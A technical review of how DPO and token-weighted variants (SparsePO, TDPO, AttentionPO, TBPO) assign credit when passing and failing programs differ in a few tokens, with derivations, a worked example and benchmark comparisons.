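When a passing and a failing program differ in a single place, DPO rewards and penalises almost the same tokens. The two effects cancel exactly for tokens before the difference, but not for those after it. DPO can therefore make correct code that follows a bug less likely, sometimes in the passing program as well. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* that a model's right and wrong answers to the same problem often differ only in an expression, an `if` block or a function.

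### Opening, middle and ending

Ren and colleagues split such a pair into a shared opening, a differing middle and a shared ending. In `lis`, the opening runs from `def` to the `a[i]` before the operator. The middle is `>` in one program and `>=` in the other, and the ending is everything after that. The margin in the DPO loss splits in the same way:

$$\Delta = \beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{opening}}\big(\rho^+_t-\rho^-_t\big) \;+\; \beta\,\big(\rho_{>}-\rho_{\geq}\big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{ending}}\big(\rho^+_t-\rho^-_t\big).$$

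Each token of the opening follows the same text in both programs, so the policy gives it the same probability in both, and so does the reference model. Its two log-ratios therefore stay equal throughout training and cancel when DPO subtracts one program's log-ratios from the other's, so the opening contributes nothing to the gradient. Training on the rest of the programs may still change the probabilities of these tokens, because the same parameters produce every token's probability.

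In the middle, the two programs have different operators at the same position. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. At this position, the gradient of $\rho_{>}-\rho_{\geq}$ is +1 for the logit of `>`, −1 for the logit of `>=` and 0 for all others. DPO therefore correctly pushes the logits of the two operators apart.

Both programs end with the same tokens, but those tokens follow different text, so DPO can reduce the loss by making `return max(best)` more probable after `>` and less probable after `>=`. Ren and colleagues object that an earlier mistake does not make the rest of the program wrong. In their example, the failing program uses an incorrect formula for an area and then correctly checks whether the result is prime. A model that has used the wrong formula should still write the correct check.

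Their objection applies to most, but not all, of the ending of `lis`. After the model has written `>=`, it can still repair the bug by writing `(a[i] != a[j])` in place of the `1` in `best[j] + 1`. Writing `1` removes this last chance of a correct program, so lowering its probability there is useful. After that, the program fails whatever the model writes in the usual last line, so the tokens of that line have an advantage of zero, but DPO still penalises them.

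### A worked example

The table below uses invented probabilities and assumes that the model has only two options at each position. It could write the opening bracket of `(a[i] != a[j])` instead of `1`, and `best`, as in `return best[-1]`, instead of `max` in the last line. The last two columns show how much one small training step changes each token's log-probability, in units of $c = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first figure is for the passing program and the second for the failing one.

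| Token | Probability in passing program | Probability in failing program | Change if nothing carries over | Change if everything carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` in the opening | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| `>` or `>=` | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.5 / −1.5 | +0.5 / −1.5 |
| `:` after the comparison | 0.999 | 0.999 | about 0 / about 0 | 0 / 0 |
| `1` in `best[j] + 1` | 0.98 | 0.90 | +0.0008 / −0.0200 | −0.0032 / −0.0160 |
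| `max` in the last line | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.0050 / −0.0800 | −0.0150 / −0.0600 |

The fourth column assumes that changing the logits after `>` does not affect the logits after `>=`, and vice versa. The shared ending then gains probability in the passing program and loses it in the failing one. But the two texts differ by only one token, and a neural network processes them in nearly the same way. The last column therefore assumes that every logit change in one program carries over in full to the same position in the other. A real model's behaviour lies between these two assumptions.

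The `1` shows how a correct token can become less likely in both programs. The passing program raises its logit by only 0.02, because the model already gives it a probability of 98%. The failing program lowers it by 0.10, because the model gives it a probability of only 90% there. If both changes carry over in full, the net change is −0.08 in both programs. The `1` becomes less likely in the passing program if more than a fifth of the failing program's decrease carries over.

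Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove a general version of this in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), for two answers that differ in one token. In the chosen answer, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises the probability of the differing token and lowers the probabilities of the tokens after it. The longer the shared ending, the larger the total drop in probability.

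The theorem assumes that changes carry over in full between the two programs. It also assumes that the model gives each shared token at least as much probability after the correct code as after the wrong code, and gives each alternative no more. The second assumption seems plausible for much of a program, but it fails where a bug makes the next token easier to predict. That token's probability then rises in both programs instead of falling.

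### Can identical tokens "confuse" the model?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *IterPref* that when most tokens are identical, the identical tokens can confuse the model about which differences matter. The derivation shows that this is true of only some of them. Identical tokens in the opening contribute nothing to the loss, however many there are. Those in the ending contribute almost nothing if the model is nearly certain of them in both programs, as it is of the colon, but they can do harm if their probability depends on which version of the middle came before.

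Ren and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model. They took correct solutions, had the model rewrite one block of each, and sorted the new blocks by whether the program passed its tests. The model scored 10.8% on LiveCodeBench when the loss covered only the rewritten block, 8.2% when it also covered the ending, and 8.1% when it covered the opening as well. The last two scores are close, as one would expect if the opening cancels.

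Adding the ending clearly lowered the score only on LiveCodeBench, so these figures overstate the evidence against it. On HumanEval, adding it raised the score from 75.6% to 77.4%, and on the other benchmarks the score fell by less than one percentage point. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to LiveCodeBench being harder.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), a paper on training models to avoid security flaws, offers another explanation, which is that a loss over all tokens weakens the signal from the few that matter. Its training data paired insecure programs with nearly identical secure versions. On one test set, 56.3% of the programs written by StarCoder2-7B had a security problem. Supervised fine-tuning on the secure versions reduced this to 31.6%, and DPO on the pairs gave 31.8%. A loss that compared only the differing tokens, with a supervised term for the rest, reduced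 it to 11.4%, so the pairs contained useful information that DPO did not extract.

In DPO, however, the operator's coefficient is $\beta$ regardless of the program's length, so identical tokens do not dilute the signal directly. The ending can still weaken the signal indirectly, because making the failing program's ending less probable increases the margin $\Delta$. This reduces the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so training changes the operator's probability less.

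*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related effect in chat models. Leaving the most frequent kinds of token out of the preference score improved the results of two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Two chat answers usually diverge within a few words, so nearly all their frequent tokens come after the first difference, where they can interfere according to the derivation.

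### How the chosen program can lose probability

In the worked example, the passing program gains probability at first, because the operator `>` gains 0.5 while `1` and `max` together lose only about 0.018. But `>` gains less as its probability approaches 1. Once `>` has a probability of 0.995 and `>=` has 0.005, `>` gains only 0.01 per step. If the other probabilities have not changed, `1` and `max` now lose more than `>` gains, and the passing program becomes less probable.

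DPO keeps training the model after the bug is practically gone. With $\beta = 0.1$, the change in the two operators' probabilities has raised the margin $\Delta$ only from 0 to 0.42. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which scales the gradient, has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.40, so training continues at about four fifths of its initial strength.

Most of that margin comes from making the failing program less probable. Raising the probability of `>` from 0.75 to 0.995 adds 0.28 to the difference in log-ratios, while lowering that of `>=` from 0.25 to 0.005 adds 3.91. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes this imbalance in general terms. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so training can keep reducing the loss by making the rejected answer less probable, whatever happens to the chosen one.

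Yuan and colleagues give a formula for any pair. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. After one small step,

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \;\approx\; c\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big).$$

The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If it exceeds the squared length of $g^+$, the chosen program loses probability. Nearly identical programs have similar gradients, so this can happen when the rejected program's gradient is larger.

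Yuan and colleagues tested these ideas by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen answer gained probability. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen one lost probability, and it lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". However, the inner product never exceeded the threshold in these cases, so the formula, which describes one small step, did not account for the fall over a whole training run.

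### DPO-Positive and likelihood displacement

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had already linked the problem to similar pairs in *Smaug* (2024). As Yuan and colleagues report, they saw the chosen answer lose probability during DPO when the edit distance between the two answers was small, meaning that few changes would turn one into the other. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model:

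$$\Delta_{\text{DPOP}} = \Delta - \lambda \max\Big(0,\; -\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\rho^+_t\Big).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. While the penalty is active, each token of the chosen program has a coefficient of $\beta + \lambda$ instead of $\beta$. In the worked example, $\lambda$ would need to be at least four times $\beta$ to stop the `1` from losing probability in the passing program. The terms for the shared opening also no longer cancel, so the model trains on it much as it would in supervised fine-tuning.

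But DPO-Positive's penalty depends on the program's total probability. The operator can add up to 0.29 to the sum of log-ratios, so the ending's log-ratios can fall by that much in total before the penalty applies. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO-Positive raised the probability of the chosen answers, while plain DPO lowered it.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In one experiment, training a model to answer "No" rather than "Never" made "Yes" much more probable. In another, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both answers were often refusals, and the model's refusal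 rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their results also limit the explanation in *Smaug*. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers, edit distance did not predict which pairs caused displacement. A score based on the model's internal representations did. If $H^+$ is the sum of the vectors with which the model represents the text before each token of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, the score is

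$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

The higher this score, the more the chosen answers lost probability. For two nearly identical programs, the two terms almost cancel and the score is close to zero. Chat pairs can score higher if the rejected answer is much longer, because the sum $H^-$ then has more terms and nearly all the inner products are positive. Two very different answers of equal length usually score below zero. Edit distance can therefore be a poor predictor of which chat pairs make the chosen answer less likely, even if one-token differences are risky in code.

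Later work confirms that displacement is common and persistent. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, 99.99% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in the second, compared with 10.91% under a modified loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that spillover between similar answers may be a cause.

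The problem also occurs outside DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that when GRPO penalises wrong answers to maths problems, correct answers can lose probability or barely gain any. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible weakened the effect in models of up to three billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that, in models that use search tools, the effect grows when the wrong answers resemble the right ones.

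Adding a supervised term that keeps the chosen answer probable seems to help. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that chosen answers lost little probability in training, though it had no comparison run without the term. Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but removing the pairs with high scores raised the refusal rate further.

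For code, the effect of displacement depends on which programs gain the lost probability. If `1` loses probability to `(a[i] != a[j])` after `>`, the change is harmless, because the two numbers always differ at that point and Python adds 1 either way. If `max(best)` loses probability to `best[-1]`, the function returns 1 instead of 2 on the list [1, 2, 0]. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that displacement is especially harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Many programs can pass the same tests, but far more fail them, so code probably faces a similar risk.

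### When whole-program DPO works

Despite these problems, training on whole programs often improves code models. The clearest example is CodeDPO, Zhang and colleagues' method for ranking programs and tests together. They drew the programming problems from concepts in open-source code and used a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, to write the candidate programs and tests. They discarded pairs whose scores were too close and trained on the more than 100,000 pairs that remained.

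Supervised fine-tuning had already raised DeepSeekCoder-6.7B's HumanEval score from 47.6% to 73.2%. CodeDPO raised it to 83.5%, or 17 more problems solved. The model's score also rose from 76.7% to 80.7% on MBPP and from 10.7% to 16.3% on the medium problems in LiveCodeBench.

The preference pairs account for only part of such gains. CodeDPO's loss also includes a supervised term that trains the model directly on the chosen programs, which counteracts displacement. The smaller DeepSeekCoder-1.3B scored 31.5% on HumanEval at the start, 39.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the best programs alone, and 42.1% after CodeDPO. The comparison with rejected programs therefore added about three of the 10.6 points, or five problems.

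Correct labels were essential. When Zhang and colleagues paired programs at random, the same model's score fell to 21.3%. More data also helped, but the gains shrank. Training on a quarter of the pairs gave 32.9%, three quarters gave 41.5%, and the full set added less than one percentage point.

A large and varied dataset may work because the irrelevant pushes partly cancel across pairs. A `for` loop appears in passing programs for some problems and in failing programs for others, while a habit that often causes failures repeatedly appears in the rejected programs. Repeating a small dataset doesn't have this benefit. Ren and colleagues found that plain DPO raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B from 70.7% to 74.4% on HumanEval and improved its scores on all their other benchmarks. When they repeated the same data for more passes, to match the number of training examples in their own method, the score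 fell to 66.5%, which they attribute to overfitting. The worked example suggests that DPO may also keep changing the ending after the model has learned the difference.

Comparisons between datasets suggest that similarity between the paired programs matters. Wu and colleagues made nearly identical pairs by having GPT-4o debug failing programs. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on whole programs from these pairs lowered its average score from 43.9% to 42.7%, even with a supervised term in the loss, while training on pairs sampled separately from GPT-4o raised it to 48.9%. But CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, trained without the supervised term, got worse with both datasets, falling from 49.3% to 47.0% with the nearly identical pairs and to 47.6% with the separately sampled ones. The two datasets also contained different problems, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of similarity.

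The source of the programs also does not fully explain the results. Miao and colleagues improved CodeQwen1.5 with pairs of its own samples, while CodeDPO succeeded with programs from another model. Nearly identical pairs are not always a poor choice. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs with long shared openings and endings because these narrow down where the error is, but it leaves the failing program's ending out of the loss.

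## Can a model learn by itself which tokens matter?

Token weights could keep DPO from penalising correct code after a bug, but this requires a way to set them. SparsePO (Christopoulou et al.) learns them during training from the preference labels alone. In a small experiment on code, it scored about the same as DPO. It gives more weight to tokens whose probability the policy has already changed, and these are not always the tokens that determine whether a program passes a test. Other methods set the weights differently, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from experiments on prose.

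### A mask on rewards and a mask on divergence

SparsePO builds on TDPO (Token-level Direct Preference Optimization), which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. TDPO adds to the DPO margin the term, described earlier, that tracks the policy's distance from the reference model at each position. This term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which SparsePO writes as

$$K_t = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

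where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

SparsePO gives each position two weights, $w_t$ for the log-ratio and $d_t$ for the divergence. The margin becomes

$$\Delta = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\big(w^+_t\rho^+_t - d^+_tK^+_t\big) \;-\; \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T^-}\big(w^-_t\rho^-_t - d^-_tK^-_t\big).$$

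The weights $w_t$ form the reward mask, and $d_t$ form the divergence mask. Christopoulou and colleagues test one version where the two masks are the same and another where they are independent.

The derivation starts from a policy that, at each position, seeks a high advantage but pays a penalty of $\beta w_t K_t$ for leaving the reference model. The best such policy is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\beta\,w_t}\right),$$

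where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the answer. A small weight loosens the restraint, so the ideal policy moves further towards the best token. In the loss, however, a small weight also shrinks the token's log-ratio. A token with weight zero is therefore free to drift, but training does not push it in any direction.

This derivation produces only one mask, which applies to both terms, so it doesn't cover the version with two independent masks. It also divides by the weight, so the weight must be greater than zero, but the learned masks contain many exact zeros.

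### Two ways to compute a mask

Both kinds of mask use the internal activity of the frozen reference model. The simpler one, MaPO, has no trained parameters. At each token, every component of the model outputs a list of numbers. MaPO averages each list, standardises the averages over the whole answer, and then averages the results over all components. As written, this formula gives weights that average zero over each answer. Many weights would therefore be negative, which would reverse the training signal at those tokens. The derivation requires positive weights, so the method presumably shifts or clips these values.

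SparsePO's other mask comes from a small network that learns alongside the policy. Let $h^{(l)}_t$ be the hidden state at token $t$ in layer $l$, meaning the vector with which that layer represents the token in its context. The network computes one value per layer and combines them:

$$w^{(l)}_t = \text{ReLU}\big(h^{(l)}_t\cdot a^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big), \qquad w_t = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} o_l\, w^{(l)}_t\Big).$$

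ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the mask leave some tokens out. The mask's only trainable parameters are $a^{(l)}$, $b^{(l)}$ and $o_l$, or about 49,000 parameters per mask for a model with 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate networks for chosen and rejected answers, but these overfitted, so they used a single network for both. The mask is needed only during training.

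The reference model is frozen, so training doesn't change its hidden states. The network can detect only what a weighted sum of those states already captures, such as whether the next token is a comparison operator, and it can't compute what the program does.

One experiment compared the learned mask with random weights between 0 and 1. The researchers trained Pythia-410M, a small general-purpose model, on chat data and averaged its seven scores on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. The learned mask averaged 8.14 and the random weights 7.51. Random weights did better on four of the seven, and the learned mask's lead came from the two that measure instruction following. A learned mask with a different setting for weight decay, which keeps parameters small, averaged 7.46. Most of the benefit may therefore come from weighting tokens unevenly, whether or not the weights are learned,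 though the experiment did not include code.

### What a weight can depend on

The derivation requires each weight to depend only on the text before its token. In `lis`, the operators `>` and `>=` would then share one weight, because both follow the same text. The formula for the learned mask appears to use the hidden state at the token itself, which would allow the two operators to have different weights. Either way, the weight cannot depend on later tokens.

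A token's effect on the tests depends on the code that follows it. In `lis`, for example, `>=` is an error in the failing version but correct in the repair that changes the line below it. SparsePO gives `>=` the same weight in both programs.

This limitation is serious for finding the bug in a particular program, but less so for training. The advantage also depends only on the text up to and including the token, because it averages over all the ways the policy might continue. A mask could in principle learn that the choice of operator often matters at this point, and give the operator token more weight.

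A weight also only sets how strongly training changes a token's probability, while the label decides whether that probability rises or falls. If a passing program contains a poor choice that did no harm, training still makes that choice more likely unless its weight is zero.

### Which weights does training increase?

Training moves each weight against the gradient of the loss. For the reward mask, this gives

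$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w^+_t} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\rho^+_t, \qquad -\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w^-_t} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\rho^-_t.$$

A token in the chosen program gains weight if the policy makes it more probable than the reference model does, and loses weight if the policy makes it less probable. The reverse is true in the rejected program. The test result affects these weights only by determining whether the whole program is labelled chosen or rejected.

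At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so the mask receives no signal until the policy has changed. After that, a token's weight and its log-ratio reinforce each other, since a larger weight makes the policy change the token's probability faster, and the larger log-ratio increases the weight further.

In the worked example from the discussion of DPO, suppose all weights start equal, the network gives the same weight to the same position in both programs, and it can adjust the weight at each position separately. After one small policy update, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the difference between the two log-ratios at that position.

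| Position | Push on the weight if nothing carries over | Push if everything carries over | Advantage of the token in the failing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` or `>=` | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.60 |
| `1` in `best[j] + 1` | 0.021 | 0.013 | −0.10 |
| `max` in the last line | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0 |

The operator correctly gains the most weight. But `max`, whose advantage is zero, gains about four times as much as `1`. Nearly all of that gain comes from the failing program. The mask gives `max` more weight because the model was less certain of it, so DPO changed its probability more. In the opening, the log-ratios still cancel, so the mask learns nothing there.

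Most pairs differ in far more than one token. If one program calls its list `best` and the other calls it `length`, the policy soon learns to favour one name over the other, and both names gain weight in the mask although neither affects a test. The mask needs many varied pairs to learn which tokens matter, because the updates from irrelevant differences cancel out only over many examples, as in plain DPO.

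Training can also reduce the loss by enlarging weights instead of improving the policy. Doubling the weight of every token that the policy already separates raises the margin, but the model still writes the same programs. The larger margin then lowers $\sigma(-\Delta)$ and slows further learning. ReLU sets no upper limit on the weights, so only weight decay and similar penalties restrain their growth.

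The loss has a simpler effect on the divergence mask. Because a divergence is never negative, the loss as printed always falls when $d_t$ shrinks in the chosen program and grows in the rejected one. But the sign in front of the divergence seems to be a mistake. In TDPO's advantage, as given by Nguyen and colleagues, the divergence has a plus sign and runs from the reference model to the policy. SparsePO's derivation averages over the reference model's tokens at this step, which also gives a plus sign. With that sign, the loss would instead fall when $d_t$ grows in the chosen program and shrinks in the rejected one. It is unclear from the formulas alone which sign the experiments used.

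### Four tasks

Christopoulou and colleagues tested SparsePO on four tasks, using a different model for each. They report the mask sparsity and the range that seemed to work best.

| Task | Model | Chosen answer | Mask sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT2-Large | Film review that a classifier rates as more positive | About 80% at first, falling to as little as 20% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Pythia 1.4B | Chat reply that people preferred | 60–80% worked best |
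| Summaries | GPT-J 6B | Summary of a Reddit post that people rated higher | 20–40% worked best |
| Code | StarCoder-1B | Program that passes its tests | 20–40% worked best |

Summaries needed masks as dense as those for code, so programs are not unusual in this respect. People judged the summaries on coverage, faithfulness and coherence, which all depend on the whole text. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that masks for helpfulness could be sparser because a single toxic term is enough to make a reply the worse of a pair.

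In sentiment control, sparsity changed greatly within a single run. The researchers propose that the mask first finds the most informative words and then adds others. The gradient suggests a similar explanation that does not involve importance, in which more tokens gain weight as the policy separates more of them. The first sparsity value cannot reflect any preference, because the mask receives no signal until the policy has changed. Raising the constant $\beta$ to 0.8 also changed how far sparsity fell, and above 0.8 the trend reversed.

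The training settings also differed between tasks, which makes the sparsity figures hard to compare. The researchers list an L1 parameter for both masks only in the helpfulness task. This is apparently the standard penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and it alone could make the masks sparser. The two tasks with dense masks also had short training runs. The summarisation run had about 156 updates, from one pass over 40,000 pairs of summaries in batches of 256, and the code run had about 170.

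The method had some success on prose. In sentiment control, MaPO reached higher scores than DPO at a moderate distance from the reference model, while SparsePO let the policy move much further from it with little or no loss in sentiment scores. On summaries, SparsePO balanced relevance and variety better than DPO or TDPO, but did worse on a measure that combines variety with faithfulness. The differences disappeared at the highest sampling temperature, where the model's choices are most random.

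After training for helpfulness, the SparsePO model with a shared mask averaged 6.65 on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 5.74 for DPO. The starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 7.22, so both methods lowered the score, but SparsePO lowered it less. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Christopoulou and colleagues report that win rates rose by 10 percentage points for summaries and 3 for dialogue. The abstract of that version no longer mentions code.

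### The experiment on code

The code experiment used the 183 training problems that yielded usable pairs, plus 40 more for validation. The researchers trained the model for 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. They then sampled 100 programs for each test problem.

| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
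| StarCoder-1B before training | 12.22 | 38.41 | 17.83 | 59.60 |
| DPO | 14.61 | 46.34 | 21.36 | 62.40 |
| TDPO, first version | 14.46 | 46.34 | 21.58 | 61.60 |
| MaPO | 14.12 | 42.07 | 20.93 | 62.20 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 14.15 | 42.68 | 20.92 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, independent masks | 14.39 | 44.51 | 19.81 | 62.00 |

All the methods improved on the starting model. On HumanEval pass@1, DPO scored 0.46 and 0.22 percentage points higher than the two versions of SparsePO, and both differences amount to less than one of the benchmark's 164 problems.

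SparsePO's best result is 64.8% on MBPP pass@100, or 324 solved problems against 312 for DPO. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the shared mask may have made the programs more varied. More variety should also have helped on HumanEval, but the same model solved six fewer problems than DPO on HumanEval pass@100. The version with independent masks solved fewer than DPO on both benchmarks.

Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 samples passes, so a single lucky sample can decide the result. Suppose SparsePO and DPO differed on 40 MBPP problems, with SparsePO solving 26 of them and DPO the other 14. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. The paper compares several methods on six scores each, so one gain of this size is not surprising.

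The researchers also chose $\beta$ for each method from eight values by comparing pass@10 on HumanEval, one of the two test sets. This probably makes all the HumanEval scores slightly too high. They report only one score per method, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

An experiment of this size could have detected a large benefit from learned masks, and it found none. It cannot rule out a benefit of a few percentage points, or show how well the method would work with tens of thousands of pairs, a stronger model or nearly identical programs.

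### Why were the masks for code dense?

Christopoulou and colleagues think the masks were dense because many tokens matter. An error in a program's signature, indentation or return values can make it fail. This agrees with the conjunction model, and with Schulte and colleagues' finding that nearly two thirds of random edits broke a program.

However, a token can be necessary without needing any weight in training. Both versions of `lis` would fail without `def`, but both have it, and the model almost never gets it wrong. Preference training needs to find the places where the model might generate a different token and that token would change whether the program passes its tests. A program could have hundreds of necessary tokens but only a handful of these places.

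The other explanation is that few tokens were important and the mask did not find them. Sparsity for code stayed within about four to six percentage points throughout training, so the mask changed little, perhaps partly because the run was short. In one update, the AdamW optimiser changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. If the mask network had the same learning rate as the policy, 0.0000005, 170 updates could move each of its parameters by less than 0.0001. Many tiny changes can add up, but the final masks may still largely reflect the network's random starting values.

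Mask sparsity is also a crude measure because it counts only exact zeros. A mask with a weight of 1 on the operator and 0.01 on everything else would have a sparsity of zero, even though it concentrates almost entirely on the right token. The paper gives examples of weighted words for film reviews, where the independent mask picked out "watch it again", but none for programs.

The second explanation seems more likely for this experiment, because the mask changed little and brought no clear gain over DPO. Both may be partly true, since two independently written programs usually differ in many places that matter. The dense masks are therefore weak evidence about how many tokens determine whether a program passes its tests.

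### Weights from other models

TDPO tracks the divergence at every position, but it weights every token's log-ratio equally, regardless of importance. In Christopoulou and colleagues' code experiment, its first version scored about the same as DPO, and its second version scored lower, with 13.30% on HumanEval pass@1 and 19.93% on MBPP.

Results on prose conflict. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on chat preferences with each method, including two versions of their own, TBPO-Q and TBPO-A. They then averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

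| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 34.42 | 66.82 | 75.12 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 39.34 | 70.38 | 78.92 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 39.04 | 70.50 | 79.22 |

TDPO beat DPO with Llama 3 but not with Mistral. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that TDPO did much worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, even with Llama 3. Adjusted for answer length, TDPO's win rate against a GPT-4 model was 37.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. They used carefully tuned settings from an earlier study for DPO but not for TDPO, which may explain part of the gap.

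*TIS-DPO* (Liu, 2025) weights tokens by importance. It compares the probabilities that two models give to a token, where one model is more likely to produce good answers and the other bad ones. A large difference suggests that the token matters. TIS-DPO improved on earlier methods in harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, and the highest weights appeared to fall on key tokens, but the reported tasks do not include code. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, its averages were only slightly above DPO's.

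Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, go further and exclude most tokens from the policy's training. They first train a model with DPO and use its log-ratios to estimate each token's reward. They then use these estimates to select the tokens they train the policy on. The first model can be much smaller than the policy, which had up to 16.8 times as many parameters.

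For programs, this approach has the same weakness as SparsePO. DPO changes the probability of `max` after `>=` more than the probability of `1`, so selecting tokens by its log-ratios would favour the wrong one. TIS-DPO would have the same problem if its two models learned from whole programs in the same way.

### Weights from attention

In AttentionPO, by Huang and colleagues, the reference model itself compares the two answers. It receives both in one prompt, without their preference labels, and responds with A or B to choose between them. To produce that letter, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each token contributes. AttentionPO averages the last layer's weights across attention heads, then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order.

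The method then scales the weights so that they average 1 over each answer. Language models give the first token a great deal of attention whatever it is (8.25% of the total in Llama 3 8B Instruct), so AttentionPO resets its weight to the average.

Unlike a SparsePO weight, an attention weight can depend on both answers in full. By the time the model outputs its verdict on the two versions of `lis`, it has processed the line that makes `>=` an error. But the weights are useful only if the model can detect the error, and it has to output the verdict in a single token, without working through an example. A model that often writes `>=` by mistake may also miss it when comparing answers. AttentionPO uses the weights even when the verdict is wrong.

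The tokens with the highest average weights were mostly words that express a judgement, such as "True", "No" and "Neutral". In many chat responses, such a word is the answer itself, but programs rarely contain a token that shows whether they are correct.

AttentionPO often did well on chat benchmarks. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 60.8%, against 49.0% for DPO, but on Arena-Hard it scored 52.1% against DPO's 54.0%. With a version of Llama 3 that had only supervised fine-tuning, it beat DPO on Arena-Hard, by 49.7% to 38.5%, but trailed on AlpacaEval, by 21.6% to 22.9%. Another language model judged the answers in every case.

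The first and last layers gave better results than the middle ones. Huang and colleagues also asked the model to say in words how important each token was. It could not reproduce all the tokens, so they asked it to rate longer passages instead and discarded most of the data. This cruder version scored 61.4% on Arena-Hard, well above the original, but scored lower than the original on the other benchmarks. They tested AttentionPO only on following instructions and left reasoning and other specialised tasks to future work.

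### Comparing tokens position by position

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen and colleagues instead apply the Bradley–Terry model to single tokens with a method called TBPO. At each position, the probability that the chosen answer's token is preferred to the rejected answer's token depends on the difference between their scores. TBPO-Q uses the expected reward after each token as the score, and TBPO-A uses the advantage.

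Because the two tokens usually follow different text, the comparison needs a correction. In TBPO-Q, this is

$$\kappa_t = \frac{Z(x, y^-_{<t})}{Z(x, y^+_{<t})},$$

where $Z$ measures how promising an unfinished answer already is. In `lis`, the text before the operator is the same in both programs, so $\kappa_t$ is 1 and TBPO compares `>` with `>=` directly. After the operator, the passing program is the more promising one and $\kappa_t$ falls below 1. If the estimate is right, this stops the word `best` on the next line from getting credit for the correct operator before it.

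TBPO-Q estimates $Z$ with a small network that learns from the same preference labels, which do not determine the value of an unfinished program. To make up for this, TBPO assumes that the chosen answer's token is preferred at every position. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that better local choices are not always enough and describe the method as a surrogate for the preference between whole answers.

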